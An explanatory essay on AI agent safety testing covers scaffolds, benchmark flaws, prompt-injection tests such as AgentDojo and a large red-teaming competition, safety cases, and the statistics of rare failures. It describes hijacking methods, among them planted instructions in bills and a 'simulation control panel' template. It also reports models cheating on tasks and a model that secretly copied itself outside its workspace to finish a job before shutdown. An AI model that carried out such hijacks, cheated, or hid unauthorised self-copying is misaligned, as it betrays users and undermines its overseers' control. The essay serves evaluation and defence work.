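# Whether tests can make AI agents safe, and whether companies have reason to build them

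## What an AI agent is, and what an accepted safety test would be

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account, with limited human supervision. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, which by itself can only produce text. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle work in health care. There is no generally accepted test for showing that an agent is safe. Test scores still influence decisions before release and guidelines for procurement, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one safety benchmark, although researchers rarely check what the scores measure.

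A small firm might connect an assistant to its inbox, accounts and bank, and tell it to pay suppliers' invoices when they are due. The assistant's model receives a list of new emails and outputs a command to open one. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the email's text to the model, which then outputs another command, such as one to look up the supplier in the ledger. After a few more rounds, the model outputs the command to transfer £840. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) defines an agent by this loop of reading the current state, choosing an action, executing it and observing the result. The software around the model, with its tools, memory, permissions and instructions, is called the scaffold or, in many papers, the harness.

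Now suppose the assistant pays a forged invoice. Several things may have gone wrong. The model did not flag that the account number had changed since last month. The scaffold had trimmed its memory and dropped the email in which the real supplier warned customers about a fraud. The firm had set no limit on transfers to new payees, so nothing stopped the payment once the model ordered it. Anyone could write to the inbox, whereas the same assistant would not have received the forgery if its invoices came only from a purchasing system closed to strangers. The forger may even have hidden instructions for the assistant in the invoice, which is called agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls such attacks particularly difficult to defend against because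 neither the user nor the developer controls the material.

Researchers have begun to vary these parts to see how each affects safety. In *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, two models running in the same scaffold each completed 97.2% of the tasks that check competence, but the success rates of attacks on them differed by 39.3 percentage points. The choice of model therefore affected safety in a way that could not be predicted from the competence scores. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 pairings of model and scaffold on 128 simulated workflows and found that the ranking of models by safety changed substantially from one scaffold to another. Permissions can matter as much. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated airline agent that could cancel a flight the customer had already flown, because the rule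 against it appeared only in the agent's written instructions. A simple check in the booking tool would have made the error impossible. Across the three benchmarks they examined, when rules that tools could have enforced appeared only in the instructions, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks.

Testing the model is therefore not the same as testing the agent. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes what is tested as a model operating through a particular harness in a particular environment. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) recommends that developers test the assembled agent, and test it again whenever the model, instructions, tools or orchestration change. Nobody yet knows which parts of a scaffold change behaviour most, and the paper acknowledges that its own results don't show this. The advice is demanding for the firm with the invoice assistant, which would have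 to retest it after connecting a calendar because the earlier result might no longer hold.

### Four kinds of test

An evaluation is any structured test of an AI model or agent, and a benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring. The term "safety testing" covers at least four different activities.

Capability tests measure what an agent can do. Safety testers often hope for a low score, for instance on hacking. Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, described how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked whether a model could copy itself across the internet. Its researchers searched for the best prompts, supplied useful tools and gave the model extra training, so that a failure would be good evidence that the model lacked the ability. A model that fails under those conditions very probably cannot do the harm in question, but the result does not show what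 harm it might do with the abilities it has. High scores on useful work are even weaker evidence of safety, because an agent can reach the right result through harmful steps that a check on the outcome alone will miss, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) documents.

Propensity tests measure what an agent tends to do when it could do otherwise. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, records how often models take illegitimate shortcuts, such as using a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that asking a model how it would behave is not enough, and that testers must place the agent, including its scaffold, in realistic situations with genuine opportunities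 to misbehave. A good result shows that the agent seldom misbehaved in the situations the testers thought of, but not how it would behave in others.

Other tests check an agent's safeguards, which are the filters, permission checks and monitors around it. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. For example, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI has run its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents in which agents try to evade or disable them. A safeguard that passes has withstood those attacks at that level of effort, but it may still fail against an attack that nobody tried.

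Audits of company practice examine whether the developer follows its own procedures, who can stop a release, and how it handles incidents. A clean audit shows that the company does what its policies require, but not that the policies are good enough, let alone that a given agent is safe. The firm in the example could have good results of all four kinds and still not know how often its assistant will pay a forged bill.

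### Five conditions for an accepted test

A test would have to meet five conditions to settle whether an agent is safe enough for some use in a way that people who do not trust the developer would accept.

1. It has a defined property, stated precisely enough that two examiners would agree on whether a given action violates it.
2. It has an agreed procedure, covering the scaffold and permissions as well as the tasks.
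3. It has a pass mark, set before anyone sees the results.
4. Outsiders can repeat it and get the same answer, within a known margin.
5. There is evidence that systems which pass do less harm in use than systems which fail.

The last condition matters most. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what its designers meant to measure.

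A car crash test meets all five. In a frontal test, a laboratory crashes a car into a barrier with dummies in the seats. The test measures a narrow property, how well the car protects its occupants in that kind of collision, using sensors in the dummy's head, chest and legs. Published protocols fix the speed, the barrier and how the dummies sit. Regulations set limits for the readings, and consumer programmes turn the readings into ratings. Any laboratory with the equipment can buy the same model of car and repeat the test, and it should get much the same readings because cars of the same model are very similar. Researchers have also used traffic authorities' records of fatal crashes to check whether the test predicts real outcomes, and they have generally found that people die less often in the cars that did well.

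People rely on the test because it covers one thing and road records confirm its results. It doesn't show that the car is safe in every sense, since it doesn't cover the brakes or a drunk driver. Other industries take a similar approach to rare disasters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and contrasts such explicit figures with agent evaluations that report an average success rate.

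AgentHarm, a typical agent benchmark among those Hong and colleagues reviewed, includes a user's request to forge a passport, which the agent ought to refuse. Its designers never tell the agent that safety should override obedience, so readers have to infer from the scoring what property the benchmark measures. The procedure is also only partly specified, because a benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring but lets testers choose the scaffold. *HarnessRisk* found that running the same tasks through different scaffolds can change the ranking.

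Pass marks are mostly missing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a benchmark of 2,000 cases, Agent-SafetyBench, on which none of 16 models scored above 60% for safety. That sounds bad, but nobody has agreed what score would be good, and it is not obvious that any single score could be. Rabanser and colleagues offer a formula that makes the difficulty plain. Their safety score is

$$1 - p \times s$$

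where $p$ is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a constraint and $s$ is the average severity of those violations, with 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An invoice assistant that empties the account in 2 tasks out of 100 scores 1 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.98. One that copies in the wrong colleague, a low-severity breach, in 8 tasks out of 100 scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98 as well. No firm would treat the two alike. Rabanser and colleagues are alert to what averages hide: they keep safety out of their overall reliability score, on the ground that an agent can behave well 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They also leave deliberate attacks out of scope, so the forged invoice would not figure in their score at all.

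Outsiders can in principle repeat many agent benchmarks, because they are public, but an agent's scores vary from run to run. Wiedmann and colleagues ran agents more than 18,000 times on four scientific tasks, across 432 configurations per task, and found that about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. They measured performance in one family of models, so the figure may not apply to safety tests or other models. Still, an outsider who reruns an agent benchmark can at best reproduce a rate within a margin of error, and benchmark authors seldom report that margin. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

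The benchmark is least useful for prediction. Bengio and colleagues conclude that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and they add that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to tell whether current safety practices reduce risk. There is not yet a record of incidents involving agents comparable to the record of road deaths.

### What 80 benchmarks mean by "safe"

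AgentHarm is not an outlier. Hong and colleagues tried to collect every benchmark that tests the security or safety of tool-using agents, to see what requirement each one states. They searched arXiv, the preprint server where most machine-learning papers appear, for January 2022 to March 2026 and found 553 papers. They removed those on robotics and reinforcement learning, where "agent" has another meaning, which left 413. They then used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts, after checking that its labels closely matched a researcher's on a sample of 100. This left 301 papers, which they inspected by hand, and they kept 80.

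Forty-nine of the 80 (61%) give the agent no safety or security requirement. Another 19 state only a general goal, such as declining anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Seven (9%) contain rules that one could check against a record of what the agent did, and the remaining five were too unclear to classify. A checkable rule in CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car voice assistants, requires the agent to list the details of the action and get the user's explicit confirmation before using certain marked tools.

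The unstated requirements conflict with one another. MobileSafetyBench requires an agent to ask the user's permission every time before it shares private information, while another benchmark, MPCI, requires it to judge whether the social context makes sharing suitable. An agent that always asks passes MobileSafetyBench but may do needlessly badly on MPCI. LPS-Bench classes an agent as unsafe if it "adheres too rigidly to instructions while ignoring implicit intent". Hong and colleagues dispute this, because a hospital may want rigid adherence when an agent changes a medical record. They also found a conflict within a single benchmark, CRMArena-Pro, which expects the agent to refuse one question about a sales lead as a breach of privacy but to answer another that is worded almost identically.

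Leaving the requirement out is defensible for a task such as forging passports. Few people would call an agent safe if it refused to forge them only when told to, and a benchmark that stated the rule could not distinguish that agent from one that refused without being told. The defence is weaker for privacy, where decent people and different firms disagree about the right action, and an examiner cannot mark an answer wrong without first saying what was right. Hong and colleagues also argue for hard-coded checks over trained good behaviour, and they acknowledge that benchmarks may reflect researchers' interests more than the needs of companies that deploy agents. Their count of what the benchmarks state does not depend on that argument.

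The weakness extends beyond agents. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a wider review, found that only 38% of safety benchmarks ground their definitions in an established framework, regulation or social standard. It also found that 68% rely on single exchanges with a model, which are very different from the many steps an assistant takes to work through an inbox. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) attributes the problem partly to the fact that safety depends on values and context, unlike a sum, which has a right answer.

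### Two questions

In 2024 METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told Henshall that "the evals are not ready". Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that systematic evaluations of the reliability of agents were still "limited and lack standardisation", and that computer scientists could not give the robust, quantified assurances that mature safety-critical industries often have to give. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that it is still unclear what makes a good evaluation of an agent, or even what evaluators should evaluate.

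NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* followed a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems acted in ways their developers did not expect. In it, Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce and chair of an industry group of evaluators, would not say whether current evaluations are sufficient. "There isn't easily a single answer," he said, because it depends on how powerful a model is, what people use it for and who has access to it. He also said evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has. His view is compatible with an accepted test for one use, such as paying invoices under a fixed spending limit, but offers little support for a single certificate that covers an agent in every use.

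People disagree about whether a test that meets all five conditions is possible for agents. Optimists can point to narrow agents. Hong and colleagues found checkable rules that hold across tasks in five benchmarks, all of which concern agents with a bounded job and a short list of tools. Doubters have in mind an agent with a browser and an open-ended task, for which nobody can list the possible situations in advance. People also disagree about who would have reason to build such a test. Building one requires agreeing on definitions, paying for the runs and then collecting years of evidence on harm in use. A company that did this would bear the cost while its competitors and the public shared the benefit, so it would have little reason to do the work unless its customers, its insurers or the law gave it one.

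## The case that testing can make agents safe enough

Engineers usually test a machine until something breaks, fix what broke and test it again, rather than prove that the machine is safe. After enough rounds, people trust it for a particular job. Some people who test and build AI agents expect the same procedure to work for agents. They think the tests that would show whether agents are safe enough are missing because hardly anyone has worked on them yet.

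Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides on a release. The US government does such work through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of its standards agency, NIST. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls public attack competitions "a valuable tool for improving and assessing the security of frontier models". Anthropic proposed the competition the paper covers, and OpenAI, Meta and Amazon helped design its scenarios. In a comment to NIST listed in its *All Governances Papers*, the evaluator Apollo Research asked for faster progress on "the science of misalignment evaluations", meaning tests of whether a model pursues ends its developer never intended.

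Testing has already produced some evidence about why AI systems game their tasks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not do so in pursuit of some long-term goal beyond the task. Mallen only partly supports the case for testing, since he also said that results often reveal little outside the settings tested.

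The argument depends on failed tests usually showing developers something they can fix, and on the fix usually still working against the next, harder test. It can hold even if today's tests aren't good. Agent hijacking is a good area in which to check this, because researchers have been publicly attacking agents, defending them and attacking them again since 2024.

### A hijacking test from start to finish

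*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulated workplaces where an agent can do realistic work without harming anyone. They cover office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. In the banking workplace, a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, which is nearly the job of the invoice assistant described earlier.

The testers then choose a goal for the attacker, for instance to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. They write an instruction to do this and plant it in text the agent must read to finish its job, such as the bill. The most effective wording was an "important message", addressed to the model by name and signed with the user's name, which told the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the original one.

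When the test runs, the agent opens the file, and the planted message enters the model's input along with the user's request. A language model has no formal way to tell instructions from data, so it may treat the message as an instruction. If it outputs a transfer command, the imitation bank changes its records just as a real one would.

Two small programs score the result by inspecting the records and the agent's output. One checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and the other checks whether the attacker got what he wanted. Both scores are needed because an agent that refused to do anything would be secure but useless. Debenedetti and colleagues used programs because a message that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model used to judge it. The choice of scorer can also change the figures. In *INFUSE* (2026), a later hijacking benchmark, a judging model counted 19.6% of attack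 runs as successes and a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

AgentDojo pairs every user task in a workplace with every attacker goal in that workplace. Banking has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs, and the four workplaces together have 629. When the planted message named both the user and the model correctly, the attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. With the wrong user's name, it succeeded in 23.2%. Attacks succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack workplace, where the attacker controls much of what the agent reads, but never when the goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal details.

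Debenedetti and colleagues then tried several fixes, of which a tool filter was the most effective. Before reading anything an outsider could have written, the model picks the tools it needs for the task, and the scaffold withholds the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails gets the tool for reading them but cannot send one, even if a planted message tells it to. On the retest, the attack succeeded 7.5% of the time.

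But the filter doesn't protect the agent that pays bills, because the transfer tool it needs for its job is also all the thief needs. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the task are likewise enough for the attack. The filter also fails when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need, and Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that an attacker could get around it by telling the agent to wait for a later task that comes with the right tool.

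A supporter of testing would say that this is how the cycle should work. The retest showed a large improvement and revealed which cases the fix had missed. Those cases suggest a different fix. The bank's tool could refuse to pay anyone the user had not approved.

### When the attackers get a turn

The weakness in this account is that the attacks stayed the same while the defences changed. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports tests that used new attacks as well as existing ones. CAISI used AgentDojo to test agents running on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting hijacking at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute, its British counterpart, to write attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks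 on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces.

The 11% figure measured only how well the model resisted attacks that people had already thought of, so anyone who relied on it would have been badly misled. A developer can lower that number without making the agent much harder to hijack. CAISI concluded that hijacking tests must adapt to each new system. This seriously qualifies the case for testing, because a passing result stops being valid when someone invents a better attack.

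The exercise does support their claim about work not yet done. In only several days, CAISI's staff repaired bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and added attacks that try to make the agent run a stranger's program, send out the user's files in bulk, or email personalised phishing links to everyone the user is meeting. These attacks often worked, and the public test had covered none of them. Other researchers can now build on the result, because Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* makes a version with the US extensions available in a public library of tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the framework now has over 900 pairs of tasks.

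### One attempt is not enough

Most of these percentages come from trying each attack once. A real attacker can try again, and emails are almost free. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The part in brackets is the chance that one try fails. Raising it to the power $k$ gives the chance that all $k$ tries fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

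CAISI measured this directly by attempting attacks with five different goals, among them running a malicious script and stealing a login code, 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on one try to 80% within 25. That is a big increase, but with $p$ at 57% and $k$ at 25, the formula predicts practically 100%.

One reason for the gap is that 57% is an average over very different goals. If four of the five attacks eventually worked and the fifth never did, the average could never exceed 80%, however many times they were tried. Putting an average into the formula can only overstate the result or leave it unchanged, because the curve flattens as $p$ rises. The tries may also not be independent. The same text sent to the same model meets the same defences each time, so a model that reliably recognises a trick will probably keep doing so.

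Newer figures show the same pattern. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The formula would have predicted about 38% for 15 attempts. A tester who stopped after one attempt would have understated the risk by a factor of six, and one who relied on the formula would have overstated it by nearly a factor of two. It therefore makes sense to measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly.

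Deciding how many tries to allow is harder. A firm might well notice 100 forged invoices in its inbox, but a thief can send one invoice to each of 100 firms that use the same assistant. *AgentCanary* (2026), which tested agents in working computer environments, argues that the main danger of hijacking comes from its persistence and scale, since even moderate success rates add up as agents do more. A test designed for one customer may therefore allow far fewer tries than the attacker has.

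### Thirteen models and 272,000 attacks

Further evidence on human attackers comes from a competition that Gray Swan, an AI red-teaming company, ran with several developers, CAISI and the UK institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

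In one scenario, a user asks an agent to look for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judging model checked whether its final reply to the user revealed the attack. The second check matters because few users would read the long record of what the agent did. If the reply looks normal, they may not notice the attack until the deadline has passed.

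The participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their success rate was highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and lowest against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

Supporters of testing point out that attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the least robust model as against the most robust. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a model's score on a hard science exam and its resistance to attack. A model's family and training seemed to matter more. If so, that is encouraging, because developers control training. AgentDojo had found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack. If that pattern had held, agents would have become harder to secure as they improved.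 In the competition, however, Anthropic's most capable model was also its most robust. CAISI adds that comparisons like these can help customers choose a model.

A second result suggests progress over time but needs careful reading. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, people had developed some of these attacks by trial and error against Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas nobody in the competition had attacked Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the improvement may therefore be real, and some may only reflect that the attacks were old, which is also easy to overlook with the 11% figure.

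Critics consider the main finding to be that every model failed. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) summarizes the result as "no model came out clean". Successful attacks increased roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas. One template, a claim that the agent is inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with minimal changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker needs only one success. If Opus 4.5's 0.5% attack success rate held for every try and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be about 39%.

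The percentages are a poor guide to the risk in a real office because the contest's conditions were different. Unlike a stranger writing to an inbox, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off the filters that they normally put in front of their models. These conditions favored attackers, but attackers were also limited to one message, with no chance to follow up. Anthropic's part in the contest gives some reason to doubt the ranking, though participants saw the models only under random names and so could not have deliberately favored one.

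The spread helps a firm choose between models, but the fact that every model failed matters more to a firm deciding whether to let any of them read strangers' emails and move money without further protection. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences in the surrounding system, including designs that keep untrusted text from influencing what the agent does next.

Figures for newer models support this case. Schneier on Security reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% for the best model from another company. The figures appear to be Anthropic's own, so an outside test would be stronger evidence. According to the blog, preventing these attacks is "impossible in the general case", but developers are getting much better at blocking specific ones.

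### Repairing the tests

Supporters have several remedies for tests that developers could memorize or that miss what goes wrong in use. One is to hide the test items and keep replacing them. Gray Swan published the software for its competition but held back most of the successful attacks, releasing only 95 that had worked on an open model and on none of the closed ones. It runs the full set for others on request. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold further competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), continuously added participants' attacks to public benchmarks. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Gray Swan researcher Andy Zou argues that benchmarks with fixed attacks create a false sense of security.

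Keeping test items secret makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the test, and replacing the items makes it harder to compare one year with the next. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts at the earlier contest, or 3.4%. The overall rate in the later one was 3.2%. The models and tasks were different, and the later contest usually demanded concealment as well, so the similar rates don't mean that agents had barely improved. Running some older models through each new set of items would help, but it would need funding.

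Another remedy is to test the whole agent, including the routes by which an attack can reach it. *LivePI* (2026) planted attacks in different places and found that their success depended heavily on the route. Attacks hidden in local documents never worked on Claude Opus 4.6 but worked half the time on GLM-5. The software tested labelled messages from other members of a group chat as if they came from the user, but gave tool results a different label. The same malicious request can therefore be more dangerous in a chat than in a file. Testing the model alone would not reveal this, and the scaffold's programmers could change the label.

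Companies can also monitor agents after release, which can catch attacks that nobody had invented when the tests took place. The monitor has to check the agent's actions as well as its final reply, since most of the successful attacks in the competition were designed to leave no trace in that reply. Busy agents produce too much for people to read, so the monitor is often another model, which also needs testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, measured how reliably a monitoring model could detect certain kinds of behaviour in Reflection's new model, Beam. The monitor did well at detecting when Beam had copied a planted answer because an authority supposedly endorsed it, scoring about 0.90, but badly at detecting when Beam had changed an ethical judgement to agree with the user. Its usefulness to a company would therefore depend on which kind of misbehaviour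 the company was worried about.

### Safety cases

Supporters do not expect any one of these tests to be enough alone, so they would put the results into a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used safety cases. The argument starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. It also states the assumptions behind the evidence, so that a critic can challenge a specific step.

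For the invoice assistant, the main claim might be that fraudulent bills will cost the firm no more than £2,000 a year. The first supporting claim is that the assistant can't pay a stranger. To ensure this, the firm sets the payment tool to reject any account that is not on an approved list. Only a person can change the list, after phoning the supplier. The evidence is an inspection of the tool's code and repeated attempts to break the rule. The model's behaviour hardly matters here, because the tool will reject the transfer even if a hijacked model orders it.

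Someone might still break into an approved supplier's email and bank accounts and send an inflated bill, so the firm limits the assistant to £500 per bill. Suppose hijacking tests suggest that 1% of such bills would get through, and 100 arrive in a very bad year. The chance that at least one succeeds is the 63% calculated above. But the loss would exceed £2,000 only if at least five succeeded, and the chance of that is about 0.3% if the attacks are independent. The same test result would be alarming for an assistant with no spending limit, because a single success could empty the account.

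A weakness in this calculation is that five copies of one successful bill are not independent. If the first gets through, the rest probably will too. The case must therefore also show that somebody will notice the first theft and stop the assistant before the fifth, and the evidence for that has to come from monitoring. The case no longer holds if the firm raises the limit or lets the assistant edit the list of suppliers.

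There is some evidence that permissions can enforce many of the rules agents need to follow. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary software could enforce 74% of the rules in the three benchmarks they examined, and that 95% of those rules needed only simple checks. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule on one benchmark from 52% to 20%, whereas an enforced check rules out the forbidden action altogether. The checks did not make the agents less useful, perhaps because an agent whose command is refused looks for a permitted way to finish the job. But about a quarter of the rules still depend on the model's judgement, even for narrow agents, and the share is likely to be larger for an agent with a browser and an open-ended task.

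Reflection's assessment of Beam is a developer's version of such an argument about a general-purpose model, and it shows how much can depend on one step. The company rated the risk of losing control of Beam as "Limited", partly on the basis of automated audits in 16 simulated scenarios, with 20 runs planned for each. In these audits, Beam never resisted shutdown or weakened the oversight of its own actions. But in one scenario, when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job, it began copying itself to an outside workspace so that a copy could finish. It never disclosed this, and it had usually acknowledged beforehand that the export was not allowed. The violation rate was 0.3 across a group of three scenarios, and all the violations came from this one, so Beam must have done it in most of the runs that counted. Reflection notes that Beam's stated aim was to finish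 the task and that it did not seem to be trying to preserve itself. A sceptic may doubt that the motive makes much difference once the copy exists, but can object to this step only because Reflection published more than the rating.

Optimists concede that this argument has limits. "Safe enough" always means safe enough for a stated use, with stated permissions and an accepted level of loss, so the case for letting an agent pay bills under £500 doesn't support letting the same model manage a pension fund. Testing can lower the estimated chance of a failure but can't show that it is zero, and the number of runs needed to learn anything about very rare failures soon becomes impractical. Debenedetti and colleagues, who built the test that much of this work relies on, expected that stopping stronger attacks would probably take significant breakthroughs in models' ability to tell instructions from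 data.

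## The case that tests cannot show an agent is safe

People who doubt that tests can show an agent is safe often begin with the number of runs needed to rule out a rare failure, which researchers at NASA calculated for aircraft software in the early 1990s. They also raise problems that no number of runs would solve. An agent that passes may have learned the wrong rule, strangers partly choose the conditions it works in, and the agent may behave differently when it is being tested.

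### What a clean record rules out

Suppose testers give the invoice assistant 3,000 simulated bills, some of them forged, and it handles every one correctly. If it fails on each bill with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, testers reject any failure rate that would produce a clean series less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the solution of

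$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, and the right-hand side is very nearly −3. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an assistant completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 runs would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. If many firms use the same assistant and it handles a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one failure a day with the same confidence, the testers would need 3 million clean runs. If one run failed, they would need about 4.7 million runs with no other failures.

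*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the same formula to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

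Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the larger estimates, of 5 to 30 billion miles, because the RAND, Mobileye and Volvo models behind them all relied on the normal distribution, or bell curve. Using crash records, he calculates that millions of miles would be enough in California, China and the United States as a whole. His objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without the bell curve. Young's own figure for Sweden is 1.9 billion miles, because fatal crashes are already very rare there and it takes more miles to show that a newcomer matches a safer standard.

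Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. Seeing it fail would take over a million years of testing on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini, who reached a similar conclusion the same year. It adds that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

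### Fixing bugs and stacking safeguards

Butler and Finelli also examined the cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that optimists about agents rely on. In one experiment they cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. But each remaining bug caused failures less often than the one before, so it took longer to find. Extending the trend, Butler and Finelli estimated that the program would be fit for flight after 23 removals, and that testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last of those bugs to appear. AgentDojo's tool filter, which stopped most hijackings, is an early gain of this kind, and it gives little idea of how long stopping the rest would take.

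A developer who combines safeguards cannot assume that they fail independently. If a model, a filter and a monitor each miss one forged bill in 1,000, independence would mean that all three miss the same bill only once in a billion. Aircraft engineers hoped for similar gains from programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A tester could easily overlook this. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a set of programs could run for 100 years without a joint failure and still be some 300 times less reliable than independence implies. A developer can be sure how often safeguards fail together only by testing the combination, which again takes the original number of runs. The problem may well be worse for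 agents whose monitor is another language model, since the two may have learned the same blind spots.

Several replies to this argument work quite well for an assistant that pays small bills. One is that agents are easier to test than cars or flight controls. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing becomes practical for software that acts rarely, if testers can run it much faster than real time. If a system received one input a month and each took a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough. An invoice assistant may pay only a few bills an hour, and testers can run thousands of copies at once. But each run takes much longer than a tenth of a second, and somebody still has to check that the agent did the right thing.

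Earlier evidence also helps. If the same assistant has already paid 27,000 real bills without an error, the firm can add them to the 3,000 test runs, which lowers the upper bound from 0.1% to 0.01%. This is fair only if the agent hasn't changed. If the developer has replaced the model, the old bills count for less, and the firm has to judge how much less.

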